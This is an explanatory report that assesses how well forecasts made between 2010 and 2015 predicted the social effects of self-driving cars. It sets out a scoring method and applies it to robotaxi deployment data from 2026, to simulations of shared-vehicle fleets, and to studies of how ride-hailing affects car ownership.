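# How well early forecasts predicted the social effects of self-driving cars

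## Robotaxis in 2026 and the effects people forecast

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), does all the driving itself, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. A car that steers and brakes on the motorway but needs its owner to watch the road does not count. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that a company runs as a taxi. For the passenger, it works much like ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft, where someone books a ride by app and a human driver arrives. In a robotaxi the driver's seat is empty, though remote staff can help a car that gets stuck.

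The definition doesn't specify who owns the car. A lot of the forecasting depends on ownership, but forecasts often mixed private cars with robotaxis. A family with its own self-driving car could work or sleep on the way to the office, send the car home to avoid paying for parking, and otherwise leave it idle for most of the day, as families do with cars now. A robotaxi company wants its cars carrying paying passengers for as many hours as possible. It also decides where they go and charges for each ride, so customers notice the cost of every trip. Private self-driving cars might therefore encourage people to live further out, while cheap robotaxis might let them own fewer cars.

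Forecasters used the term "shared autonomous vehicle" (SAV) for a self-driving car that many people use in turn, whether or not strangers ride together. A robotaxi is one kind of SAV. The deployments described below are all robotaxi fleets, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts for self-driving cars that families would own.

### What people expected

Between about 2010 and 2015, researchers, planners and companies tried to forecast how self-driving cars would change cities and travel. Some of the effects they considered were first-order, meaning that they come directly from what the technology does. A computer does not drink or look at its phone, so it should crash less often than people. Waymo, the largest American operator, says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Nusca, 2026, *What California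 regulators want from Waymo*).

A second-order effect is a change that follows from how people and institutions respond to the technology. For example, if a couple sells their second car because robotaxis cover the trips they used it for, the sale is a second-order effect. These effects are harder to forecast because the forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the technology as well as how the technology will develop.

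Six subjects come up again and again in the forecasts:

- Car ownership: households would give up one or all of their cars once a shared one cost less.
- Pooling, which means strangers with separate bookings riding in one car at the same time: low fares would make it ordinary.
- Traffic: some forecasters expected smoother flow and fewer crashes to ease congestion, while others expected easier travel and cars driving around empty to raise vehicle miles travelled (VMT), the total distance that vehicles drive with or without passengers.
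- Parking: cities would need far less of it, since a car that drives itself can leave after dropping someone off.
- Suburban growth: people would accept longer commutes, and so live further out, if they did not have to drive.
- Public transport: self-driving cars would either bring passengers to trains and trunk bus routes or take passengers away from them.

### From Phoenix to several thousand cars

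Waymo began as Google's self-driving project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, later than the industry's more optimistic target dates. The service stayed small for nearly three years.

In August 2023, California regulators gave Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise full approval for taxi services in San Francisco, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Cruise stopped operating in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. Waymo has accounted for all of California's growth since then. Passengers in the state travelled less than half a million miles a month in driverless taxis until mid-2024, and nearly five million a month by September 2025.

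Nationally, Waymo more than tripled its volume in 2025, to 15 million rides, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). That is an average of just under 290,000 a week. By February 2026 the company was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By November it was giving more than half a million, as Nusca reports, and had expanded to 15 cities. These included Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where it opened to the public in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The number of places more than doubled while weekly rides rose by about a quarter, so the new cities apparently add few rides so far.

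California has the best public data because its Public Utilities Commission requires operators to file reports. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The monthly total was a record and 50% higher than a year earlier, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above the weekly peak of the previous April. Compared with Waymo's national figure, the California count suggests that around 70% of the company's rides still take place in the state.

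Part of the slowdown had little to do with rider demand. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months from May, after its cars entered construction zones. Rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, and Hubbard notes that the drop coincided with the pause. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Service on ordinary streets continues.

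The best count of Waymo's fleet comes from a later recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently every self-driving car the company has in the country, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). An earlier recall, in June, covered 3,871, according to *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (TechSpot, 2026). If both recalls included the whole fleet, it grew by about 16% in five months. Most of the cars are in a few places. A September breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a few dozen each in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis, so the American total is higher than Waymo's.

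China has three large operators. The biggest is Apollo Go, which belongs to the internet company Baidu, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026, and its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, as 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, an account of Baidu's quarterly results. Those 30 cities include some where Apollo Go is only testing. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone over the same three months.

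Pony.ai, the second Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its quarterly filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), also reports a continuous service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou, larger than Waymo's in any single American city. WeRide, the third, also builds self-driving buses and vans. It had a fleet of more than 1,800 vehicles in more than 60 cities across 13 countries at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

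Outside the two big markets, most services are at an earlier stage. Apollo Go runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the third quarter. It is testing on open roads in London with Uber and Lyft, and on Hong Kong's airport island. Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers without a driver in Zagreb in September 2026, and says it was the first company to do so in Europe.

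### How much travel this amounts to

Robotaxis account for a very small share of trips, even in the places with the most robotaxis. California has about 39 million residents. If each makes only two trips a day, which is a low guess, they make 78 million trips a day in total. Waymo provided about 51,000 rides a day in the record month. Even allowing for some rides carrying two or three people, its share was at most about a tenth of one percent. The share in San Francisco must be a good deal higher, but outsiders cannot calculate it from the state's files because the published version redacts the number of trips in each census tract.

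In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they had ever ridden in a driverless car. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that 5% said yes and 93% said no. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey asked 8,567 adults similar questions in February and March, and about 7% said they had ridden in one, according to Batur and Pendyala in *America meets the self-driving car*.

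Both figures are probably too high. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 5% is about 13 million people and 7% is more than 18 million. Yet Waymo had given only a little over 20 million rides in total when the surveys began, and taxi services normally get much of their business from repeat customers. Group rides and rides with other companies explain some of the difference. Some respondents may also have counted riding in a friend's car with advanced driver assistance. Even an accurate figure would overstate robotaxis' share of travel, because a tourist who tried one once in Phoenix counts as much as someone who commutes in one.

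Los Angeles is a better test, because Waymo has been open to the public there since November 2024 and has one of its largest fleets in the city. Between February and May 2026, the University of Southern California asked 1,280 Los Angeles County residents how they had travelled around the area in the past year. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* reports that only 5% had used a robotaxi, while about 28% had used ride-hailing with a human driver. LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reports that about 91% had driven or ridden in a private vehicle, and that Waymo did not yet serve the county's major airports, the San Fernando Valley or the San Gabriel Valley. Many respondents therefore could not have used a robotaxi near home.

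Riders are also unrepresentative of the population. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, against 1.1% of those aged 65 and over. Among people with graduate degrees the figure was 18.1%, and men were more than twice as likely to have ridden as women. In the Pew survey, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, but Bishop reports that 40% of people who had tried one would be extremely or very comfortable, against 5% of everyone else. Riding may make people more comfortable, or people who were already comfortable may have been the first to try it.

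### Why small numbers limit the test

Even if each of San Francisco's 1,200 or so robotaxis had already led local households to get rid of ten cars, which would be a remarkable success for the forecasters, that would remove only about 12,000 of the Bay Area's several million cars. A change in fuel prices, employment or working from home could easily hide a drop of well under 1%. Effects on total traffic, parking demand and bus ridership across the region would be similarly hard to detect. A fleet this small should have no visible effect on any of these measures, whether the forecasts were good or bad.

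Many of the forecasts were also conditional, describing what would happen if, typically, shared self-driving cars carried most trips. No city is close to that, so a forecast that a city would need far fewer parking spaces if all its residents used these cars can't yet be tested. But a forecast that they would carry most trips in some city by 2025 was wrong.

Forecasts of falling car ownership generally depended on rides becoming cheap. Another difficulty is that today's fares are a poor guide to what a mature service would charge, because the operators are still losing money. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Pony.ai and WeRide also lost money that quarter, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026). Fares could fall as the companies get more use out of each car, or rise once investors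 want their money back.

Effects on individual rides and cars are easier to study. Operators' filings already show how long trips are and how far the cars drive empty, and researchers can survey passengers about how they would have travelled without a robotaxi. A few million rides provide plenty of data for this. The results come from early adopters using a partial service, so they may change as the fleets grow, but they can show whether behaviour is moving in the direction forecasters expected.

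## Which forecasts to score and how to score them

Because so few robotaxis are on the road, the early forecasters' score depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen and what counts as a miss. A critic could choose forecasts that make the whole field look foolish, while a defender could excuse almost any failure by pointing out that the cars never arrived in the expected numbers. Settling the rules before scoring helps avoid both problems. The five steps are to choose the forecasts, sort them by kind, break each one into separate claims, give each claim a verdict, and decide in advance which evidence to trust most.

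### Choosing the forecasts

A forecast qualifies if it was published between 2010 and 2015, has a named author (which can be a company or agency), and predicts an effect on how people travel or how cities use land. "Self-driving cars will change everything" does not qualify, because no outcome could count against it. Forecasts qualify regardless of whether they later became famous or came true.

The forecasts everyone remembers can't show how good the forecasters were, because they tend to be the bad ones. Suppose forecasters made 100 predictions and 60 turned out roughly right. If a critic collects the 20 most-quoted failures, the success rate in the collection is zero, and it would still be zero if 80 of the 100 had been right. A collection of famous successes has the same defect, because in both cases the critic used the outcomes to decide which forecasts to include.

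*Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, a well-known 2017 white paper by James Arbib and Tony Seba, came out two years too late to qualify. According to Changing Lanes' *There Will Still Be Private Cars in the Future* (2025), Arbib and Seba expected American regulators to approve self-driving cars nationally in about 2021, and robotaxis to provide 95% of passenger miles within ten years of that. They also expected the country's vehicle fleet to shrink by 80%, to 44 million, by 2030. The forecast is extreme, which is probably one reason people still bring it up. The deadlines for its robotaxi and fleet numbers also haven't arrived, so nobody can mark those numbers wrong yet.

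Anyone choosing forecasts in 2026 already knows something about how things turned out. The rule reduces the influence of hindsight by using only facts that a reader could have checked on the day of publication. The selection is still biased towards forecasts that were cited, because uncited ones are harder to find now. Modellers also build on one another's assumptions, so five simulations that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

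### Simulations, surveys and scenarios

To forecast with a computer simulation, a researcher models the trips people make in a city, assigns some or all of them to shared self-driving cars, and counts how many cars are needed. The count depends on assumptions about how many people use the service, how long they will wait and whether they will share a car with strangers. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 simulation of New York City in which robotaxis cut the fleet by more than half. Such results estimate how many vehicles could do the work, but they don't predict whether anyone would sell a car.

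In a survey of intentions, researchers ask people whether they would ride in a self-driving car, pay for one or give up the car they have. Before 2016 hardly any respondents had ridden in one, so they had to imagine the service. The fair test is to compare their answers with what similar people did once they could buy a ride.

In an argued scenario, the writer reasons in prose from how people behave to what a city will be like, without using a model or a sample. Readers can judge the reasoning, but they usually get few numbers to check.

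### Robin Chase's heaven and hell

*Will a World of Driverless Cars Be Heaven or Hell?* (Chase, 2014) is a good example of an argued scenario. Robin Chase, the founder and former chief executive of the car-sharing company Zipcar, published the essay in The Atlantic Cities in April 2014. She describes two futures and leaves open which one will happen.

In the hell scenario everyone owns a self-driving car, and Chase imagines her own day in it. The car drops her at a breakfast meeting in Harvard Square and drives home to park for free. It comes back at 9:30 and circles the neighbourhood because she isn't ready. Her son takes the car instead of his bike to visit a friend two miles away, and it returns empty. It circles the block for 15 minutes while she buys a present, then goes out by itself to collect the dry cleaning and, later, dinner. Chase argues that people count only petrol as the cost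 of a car trip. Once a trip no longer takes up the driver's time either, she expects them to order trips for every whim, and empty cars to cause gridlock everywhere.

In the heaven scenario people share the cars. A rider taps an app, and within two minutes a six-seat vehicle arrives, which may already carry strangers or stop for others on the way. Riders can pay extra to have the vehicle to themselves. Fares are about what public transport costs now, probably without a subsidy. Subways keep running in the densest places because nothing else moves as many people, and people still walk and cycle. Private cars, which Chase says spend 95% of their time parked, disappear from the streets and garages, and cities turn the space into cycle lanes, pavements, gardens and swimming pools.

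Chase attaches several conditions to her "heaven" scenario. People have to share trips as well as cars, because about 80% of trips have only one person in the car and she expects the real gain in road space to come from filling the seats. The fleet also needs vehicles of different sizes, appropriately priced trips and no carbon dioxide emissions. A city full of robotaxis that each carried one booking at a time would not meet these conditions.

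She ends with two questions that she thinks will decide the outcome. The first is whether self-driving cars will be so expensive that each has to be kept busy, which would push people to share them. The second is whether governments will charge a fee per mile for empty passenger vehicles. She guesses, without giving odds, that Google's cars "could be" the heaven version, since Google had bought the navigation app Waze and its venture arm had invested $258 million in Uber.

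Later retellings changed the conditions of Chase's forecast. In a passage in Streetsblog USA's *Tesla's Vision for the Future of Autonomous Cars Should Scare Us* (2016), the transport writer Yonah Freemark described Chase's heaven as also requiring renewable power and a redistributive economy to look after people who had lost driving jobs. The 2014 essay does not include the requirement about jobs. Extra conditions make a forecast harder to refute, so scoring should use the version the author first published.

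### Breaking a forecast into claims

We rewrite each forecast as a claim with five parts: a condition, a direction, a size, a date and a mechanism. In Chase's "hell" scenario, the condition is that most households own self-driving cars and nobody charges them for empty miles. The direction is more traffic, and she describes the size only as "gridlock everywhere", without a number. The mechanism is that owners ignore most of the cost of a trip. She gives no date for either future, although she mentions Google's promise that the cars would be available as early as 2017.

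If a forecast leaves out a part, such as the date, that part stays blank. Chase never gave a date, so marking her wrong for an assumed date of 2025 would score a claim she didn't make. The mechanism has its own entry because a forecast can come true by luck. If car ownership fell after a jump in petrol prices, a forecaster who had expected robotaxis to cause the fall would have predicted the direction correctly but for the wrong reason.

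### Giving a verdict

Each part of a forecast that the author specified gets one of four verdicts. "Right" and "wrong" require evidence of what happened. "Condition not met" means that the circumstances the author described haven't come about. "No data" means that nobody has measured the effect well enough or that the deadline hasn't passed. Parts with either of these last two verdicts count as not yet testable.

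Conditional forecasts need a verdict of their own because neither "right" nor "wrong" fits a forecast whose condition has not been met. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so every forecast that began with "if most trips take place in shared self-driving cars" would count as right so far, whatever effect it predicted.

Some authors also predict that the condition will hold by a certain year, so they have made two forecasts. The first is a capability forecast about what companies will be able to sell, and it is wrong if the year passes without the service. The second is about how people would respond to the service, and in that case it remains untested. If the author predicted an outcome by the same year, that prediction can also be wrong, even though people's response to the service has never been tested.

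A forecast's conditions can also hold for some people before they hold for a whole city. Someone who lives in central San Francisco and rarely drives may already have a robotaxi service good enough to replace a car. Researchers could learn something from such people about whether a forecast got the direction of a change right, but not much about whether it got the size right.

The standard way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

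The score can't be calculated without probabilities, and Chase, like many scenario writers, gave none. If a scorer supplies them, the result depends mostly on how the scorer interprets the wording. When an executive writes that something "will" happen and it doesn't, reading "will" as 100% gives a score of 1, the worst possible, while reading it as 70% gives 0.49. Verdicts avoid this problem, but they favor vague forecasts, which have fewer parts that can be wrong, so it helps to record how many parts each author left blank.

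### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence comes from studies that isolate the effects of robotaxis. Shen and colleagues studied a ride-hailing platform in Asia where customers could request a robotaxi and an ordinary car at the same time. Which one came depended on what was available at that moment, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. The researchers compared how the two groups' riding changed. Customers who had ridden in a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides a week in total, and 10.2% more rides when they requested only ordinary cars.

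That is strong evidence about the number of rides on one platform. Some of the increase seems to have come from people who also used other apps and switched, and the researchers call their evidence of growth in ride-hailing as a whole only suggestive. They studied customers who were willing to request a robotaxi, and did not examine whether any of them got rid of a car.

Operators' own data come next. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) used Waymo's California filings to track 86 million miles of driving over nearly 14 million trips, and found that the cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of the distance. These filings are the best source for scoring a forecast about empty miles, better than any survey or causal study of passengers. But they don't record how the passengers would otherwise have travelled, and the operators claim confidentiality for much of the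 detail.

Researchers have to ask riders how they would otherwise have travelled, and even honest answers can mislead. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) gives the example of a woman who sells her car because she can use ride-hailing for urgent trips. She now mostly takes public transport. If a researcher asked her about one of her rides, she would truthfully say that she would otherwise have taken the bus, and the researcher would record a passenger lost to public transport. But without ride-hailing she would have kept her car and driven, so the service is the reason she takes public transport most days.

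Riders' earlier habits can also mislead researchers. The market research firm YipitData studied receipts from established Uber customers in three Waymo markets. The 268 who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of the year, 72% more than those who never used it. Researchers who compared the two groups only afterwards would attribute to Waymo a difference that already existed. YipitData calls its results associations rather than causal estimates.

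### Ride-hailing as a stand-in

Where evidence on robotaxis is missing, evidence on Uber and Lyft is the best substitute, because they sell much the same service and compete for the same customers. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, cites YipitData's estimate that robotaxis already took 15% of spending on such rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. The two services also have similar rates of empty driving. Abdelhalim cites an estimate of more than 40% for conventional ride-hailing.

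Uber and Lyft also have a longer record to study. Hall suggests that people change how they make a trip almost at once, but that car ownership may take three to five years to respond and land use takes decades. Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list only in mid-2024. Uber and Lyft have been around since the early 2010s, long enough for households to have replaced a car or decided not to.

Price is the biggest objection. Hall cites a 2025 finding that Waymo rides cost 31–41% more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides. The gap has been narrowing, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, but many forecasters had in mind rides far cheaper than any of these. Even if ride-hailing at today's prices leaves car ownership unchanged, ownership might still fall if rides cost a third as much.

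Robotaxis also differ from Uber in having no drivers. Some people buy a car to drive for Uber, which raises car ownership. Companies control robotaxis directly. Hubbard reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% while the miles its cars drove with no ride assigned rose by 50%. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo was preparing to serve new areas. Human drivers spend their own time and fuel on empty miles, so many would probably have gone home.

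Researchers also disagree about the effects of ride-hailing. Of the seven studies of car ownership that Hall lists, two found an increase, two found no effect and three found a decrease. Ride-hailing evidence can therefore make the direction of a forecast more or less believable, but a forecast about cheap self-driving rides shouldn't be scored as wrong on that evidence alone.

### A worked example: Lyft's president on car ownership

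On 18 September 2016, John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and then its president, published an essay on Medium forecasting that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported the forecast that day. The essay came out nine months too late to qualify under the rule, so it serves only as an illustration, but a useful one because its forecast has a deadline. Zimmer had made similar remarks without a deadline, telling Fortune (2015) about a generation that "doesn't value car ownership" and Marketplace (2016) that people would "move over from car ownership" as self-driving networks spread.

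Zimmer's forecast is an argued scenario based on cost. He put the cost of owning a car at $9,000 a year and wrote that once self-driving networks cost less than that, "most city-dwellers will stop using a personal car altogether" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Lyft president says car ownership will 'all but end' by 2025*). In another passage, quoted in Digital Trends' *Lyft president*, he gave the condition and the date together. The tipping point would come "once autonomous networks provide better service at a lower cost", and by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

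Press accounts conflict on what Zimmer predicted for Lyft's human drivers. Kokalitcheva reported that they would be gone from Lyft by 2025, whereas Digital Trends reported that Zimmer expected Lyft to need more of them than ever. Neither quotes him on the point, so it is safer to leave this forecast unscored.

The condition did not hold by the deadline. In February 2026 Waymo served only six metropolitan areas, and cost was a problem even there. At an illustrative $20 a ride, $9,000 buys 450 rides, while commuting five days a week takes about 500 a year, without counting shopping or visits. Car ownership costs more now than in 2016, and robotaxis may already be cheaper for people who drive little, but not for most daily drivers. Krisher (2016), in *Exec*, quoted a sceptic, Timothy Carone of Notre Dame, who thought the technology was at least a decade away.

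A claim this large can be judged without a careful causal study. Private vehicles still carried about nine in ten of the Los Angeles County residents in the University of Southern California's survey. Zimmer's own company, Lyft, had become more cautious by the target year. Its chief executive, Risher (2025), wrote in *Motoring down the AV superhighway* that the revolution was at its beginning and would "not happen overnight".

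| Part | What Zimmer forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Self-driving networks offer better service than owning a car, for less money, by 2025 | Wrong |
| Direction | Fewer people in major US cities own cars because of these networks | No data |
| Size | Private ownership all but ends | Wrong |
| Date | By 2025 | Wrong |
| Mechanism | People give up their cars because rides cost less | Condition not met |

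The Christian Science Monitor also reports that Zimmer gave Time magazine a deadline of ten years, which would move the date to September 2026 but would not change any of the verdicts. It is still unknown whether cheap self-driving rides would lead city residents to give up their cars, because few have had that choice. Studies of ride-hailing can't settle the question, since they disagree about its effect on car ownership and don't cover the cheap self-driving rides Zimmer had in mind.

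## Car ownership

Fagnant and Kockelman, two engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, estimated how many shared self-driving cars it would take to serve the trips people already make, whereas Zimmer had started from the cost of owning a car. In *The Travel and Environmental Implications of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), they concluded that each shared car could replace about eleven private ones. Modellers call this number the replacement ratio.

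### How the 2014 simulation works

Fagnant and Kockelman's simulated city is a square, ten miles on each side, divided into 1,600 cells. It is meant to represent a mid-sized city like Austin, where shared cars would replace about 3.5% of the trips people used to drive.

The program first generates a random number of trips for each cell every five minutes, averaging 30 a day in the middle of the city and 9 at the corners. Departure times and distances follow the 2009 National Household Travel Survey, in which Americans recorded their travel for a day. Trips are between 1 and 15 miles long, and morning trips tend to head towards the centre. The program generates 60,551 trips on an average day.

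The program then sizes the fleet in 20 practice runs, adding a car whenever a traveller has waited ten minutes. It uses the average number of cars from those runs, 1,688, as the fixed fleet for 100 simulated days.

On each of those days, the program looks for a free car in each traveller's own cell, then one cell further out, and so on up to a five-minute drive away. Travellers who don't get a car go on a waiting list and are first in line five minutes later. Each car carries one party at a time.

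The program then moves cars that are still free to where it predicts demand. The most effective of its four rules divides the city into blocks two miles square and compares each block's share of the free cars with its share of the expected trips. Cars then move between neighbouring blocks to correct surpluses and shortages. Without relocation, the fleet is almost the same size, but the number of five-minute waits rises from 249 a day to 2,425. Relocation also increases empty driving.

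The average wait in this model is 18 seconds, much shorter than for a typical taxi, and fewer than one traveller in 200 waits more than five minutes. A company that accepted longer waits could use fewer cars, so the replacement ratio depends partly on how long people are expected to wait. With 1,200 cars, the average wait is about four minutes, and each car replaces more than 16 private ones by the same calculation.

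The arithmetic is a single division:

Replacement ratio = trips per shared car per day ÷ trips per private car per day

The 1,688 shared cars make 60,551 trips, an average of 35.9 each. In the national survey, licensed drivers average 3.02 car trips a day and households have 0.99 cars per driver, so a private car averages 3.05 trips (3.02 ÷ 0.99). A shared car therefore makes 11.8 times as many trips as a private car, a ratio Fagnant and Kockelman give as "around eleven" in one place and "nearly 12" in another. They say the ratio might be only 8 or 9 in a place like Seattle, where households use their cars more intensively.

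### The same calculation for Austin

A year later, Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal (2015), in *Operations of a Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for the Austin, Texas Market*, replaced the imaginary grid with Austin's actual road network. They drew 100,000 trips at random from the regional planning agency's 4.5 million daily trips and kept the 56,324 that began and ended inside an area of 12 by 24 miles. These made up about 1.3% of the region's total trips.

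It took 1,977 shared cars, making 28.5 trips each, to serve them. Dividing 28.5 by 3.05 gives a ratio of 9.3. The average wait was one minute, rising to nearly four between 5 and 6 p.m. The ratio was lower than in 2014 mainly because the trips were spread over almost three times the area, traffic was slower, and real streets are less direct than a perfect grid.

Fagnant and colleagues call even this figure "biased-high", because they assumed that every trip would otherwise have been in a private car and they left out travel outside the area. About 16% of the trips that began inside the area ended outside it, so residents would still need another way to get around perhaps a couple of times a week. The researchers thought a household with several cars would probably give up one or more but keep at least one.

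### Could replace and will replace

Like other simulations, neither paper predicts whether anyone would sell a car.

The 2014 simulation includes enough trips for about 20,000 drivers, who would normally own 19,849 cars. If they all switched to the 1,688 shared cars, the city would have about 18,200 fewer cars if they sold their own and 1,688 more if they kept them. The replacement ratio is 11.8 in both cases, because the model doesn't include fares or decisions about whether to own a car. The 2015 paper acknowledges that estimating the real effect would require models of how people choose their transport and their cars.

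The forecasters had some evidence about those decisions from car-sharing clubs such as Zipcar. Fagnant and colleagues cite an estimate that each club car had replaced 9 to 13 private ones, and the 2014 paper cites another that about a quarter of members had sold a car and a further quarter had decided not to buy one. So the simulated ratios were not absurd as guesses about behaviour. But people choose to join these clubs, and someone already thinking of giving up a car has more reason to join than someone who drives 30 miles to work. The members' behaviour is therefore much weaker evidence of what everybody else would do.

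### How many trips robotaxis make

Robotaxis provide a direct check on how many trips a shared car can make. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, by Hubbard's count. It had more than 2,100 cars in the state at the start of that month, according to the breakdown Herger reproduces. That is at most about 24 rides per car per day, and probably fewer, since the fleet figure is a minimum.

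The national average is lower, at about 16 rides per car per day if Waymo's half a million weekly rides are divided among the 4,488 cars in its latest recall. Some of those cars may not have been in service yet, and many were in cities where Waymo had just opened.

| Fleet | Trips per car per day | Ratio if every trip replaced a private-car trip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid city (2014) | 35.9 | 11.8 |
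| Simulated Austin (2015) | 28.5 | 9.3 |
| Waymo in California, September 2026 | At most about 24 | At most about 8 |
| Waymo nationally, November 2026 | About 16 | About 5 |

Waymo's California fleet drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, or up to about 170 miles per car per day, compared with 174 in the Austin simulation, so the shortfall isn't due to idle cars. But nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger, a far larger share than in the simulation.

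Thin demand probably explains only some of the gap. When Fagnant and Kockelman cut the number of trips in their 2014 model to a quarter, each car still made 31.7 trips a day. That scenario has roughly 150 trips per square mile per day, while Waymo's California service has about 100. The model also understates how hard it is to run a fleet. In the model, cars burn petrol, refuel in ten minutes, and get serious maintenance overnight without affecting the service.

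Austin would be the best place to compare, but that would require a count of rides in the city. In September, Waymo had more than 300 cars there, about 15% of the simulated fleet. They covered 150 square miles, half the simulated area.

The forecasters did fairly well on this point. A robotaxi makes roughly five to eight times as many trips a day as a private car, compared with the nine to twelve times they expected, even though the service is new and has few customers. However, the ratios in the table's last two rows are upper limits on how many private cars a robotaxi replaces. Many of Waymo's passengers would otherwise have walked or taken an Uber or a bus, and replacing those trips doesn't make anyone's car redundant.

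### One self-driving car per family

A different forecast covered self-driving cars owned by households. *Potential Impact of Self-Driving Vehicles on Household Vehicle Demand and Usage* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) describes a hypothetical couple with one self-driving car. The car takes one of them to work by 8 a.m., drives home empty, takes the other on errands, and is back at the office by 5 p.m.

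To estimate how many households could share a self-driving car, Schoettle and Sivak examined the travel diaries of 123,974 households in the 2009 national survey. They started each household with one car and added another whenever two drivers' trips overlapped in time. Unlike the surveys of intentions described earlier, their forecast didn't rely on people guessing what they would do with a self-driving car.

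In 83.7% of households no trips overlapped, so one car was enough. Another 14.7% needed two, and 1.6% needed three or more. The average fell from 2.1 cars per household to 1.2, a drop of 43%. Each remaining car would drive 75% further, 20,406 miles a year instead of 11,661, not counting its empty trips home.

Schoettle and Sivak call the 43% strictly an upper bound, and their assumptions are generous:

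- The car can always get from one driver to the other in time. If one person's trip ends at 8:30 across town and another's starts at 8:30 at home, the method counts one car as enough.
- Family members are willing to share.
- Nobody travels more because the car drives itself, and people who can't drive don't start using it.

Another problem is that the diaries cover only one day. A couple whose trips didn't overlap on a Tuesday may both need a car on Saturday, and people tend to buy enough cars for the days when they need the most cars. The number of cars these households would want is probably well above 1.2.

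This forecast can't be tested with robotaxis, because it depends on families having cars that drive home by themselves, and a robotaxi goes to its next customer instead.

### Did Uber and Lyft reduce car ownership?

Ride-hailing has been around longer than self-driving cars, so researchers have been able to measure its effect on how many cars people register. The most useful study for this is *The impact of Uber and Lyft on vehicle ownership* (Ward, Michalek and colleagues, 2021). It uses differences in when the two companies entered American cities. They had reached 224 urban areas by the end of 2017.

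The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing how car registrations per person changed in cities after the companies arrived with how they changed over the same years in cities without them. This removes the effect of any lasting difference in car ownership between cities and of any rise in registrations common to all of them. They also gave more weight to comparison cities that resembled the ones the companies had entered, and allowed each city to have its own trend.

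One study found that the arrival of Uber or Lyft raised vehicle registrations per person by 0.7% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.3%. Registrations would be expected to fall if ride-hailing mainly led people to give up their cars.

The estimated effect on registrations ranged from a fall of 11.0% in Redding, California, to a rise of 15.7% in Gainesville, Florida. Registrations fell significantly in 38 urban areas and rose significantly in 58, and in the rest the effect was too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero. The extreme estimates are not very reliable, because each city provides only one arrival to study. A more reliable pattern is that the increase was larger in cities that already had many cars per person and in cities with slow population growth.

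An earlier study by Ward and several of the same colleagues, *Effects of On-Demand Ridesourcing on Vehicle Ownership* (2019), had found the reverse. Using state-level data from 2005 to 2015, it estimated that the companies' arrival lowered registrations per person by 3% (confidence interval 0.7% to 5.5%). In the later paper, Ward and colleagues also grouped their newer data by state instead of by city, and the estimate turned negative again. Their explanation is that if the effect differs from city to city, averaging over states gives some places more weight than others and can change the sign. The city figures seem more relevant, because that is where people use the services, but an effect that changes sign with the choice of boundaries isn't a firm basis for a conclusion. That sensitivity may also partly explain why the seven studies that Hall lists disagree.

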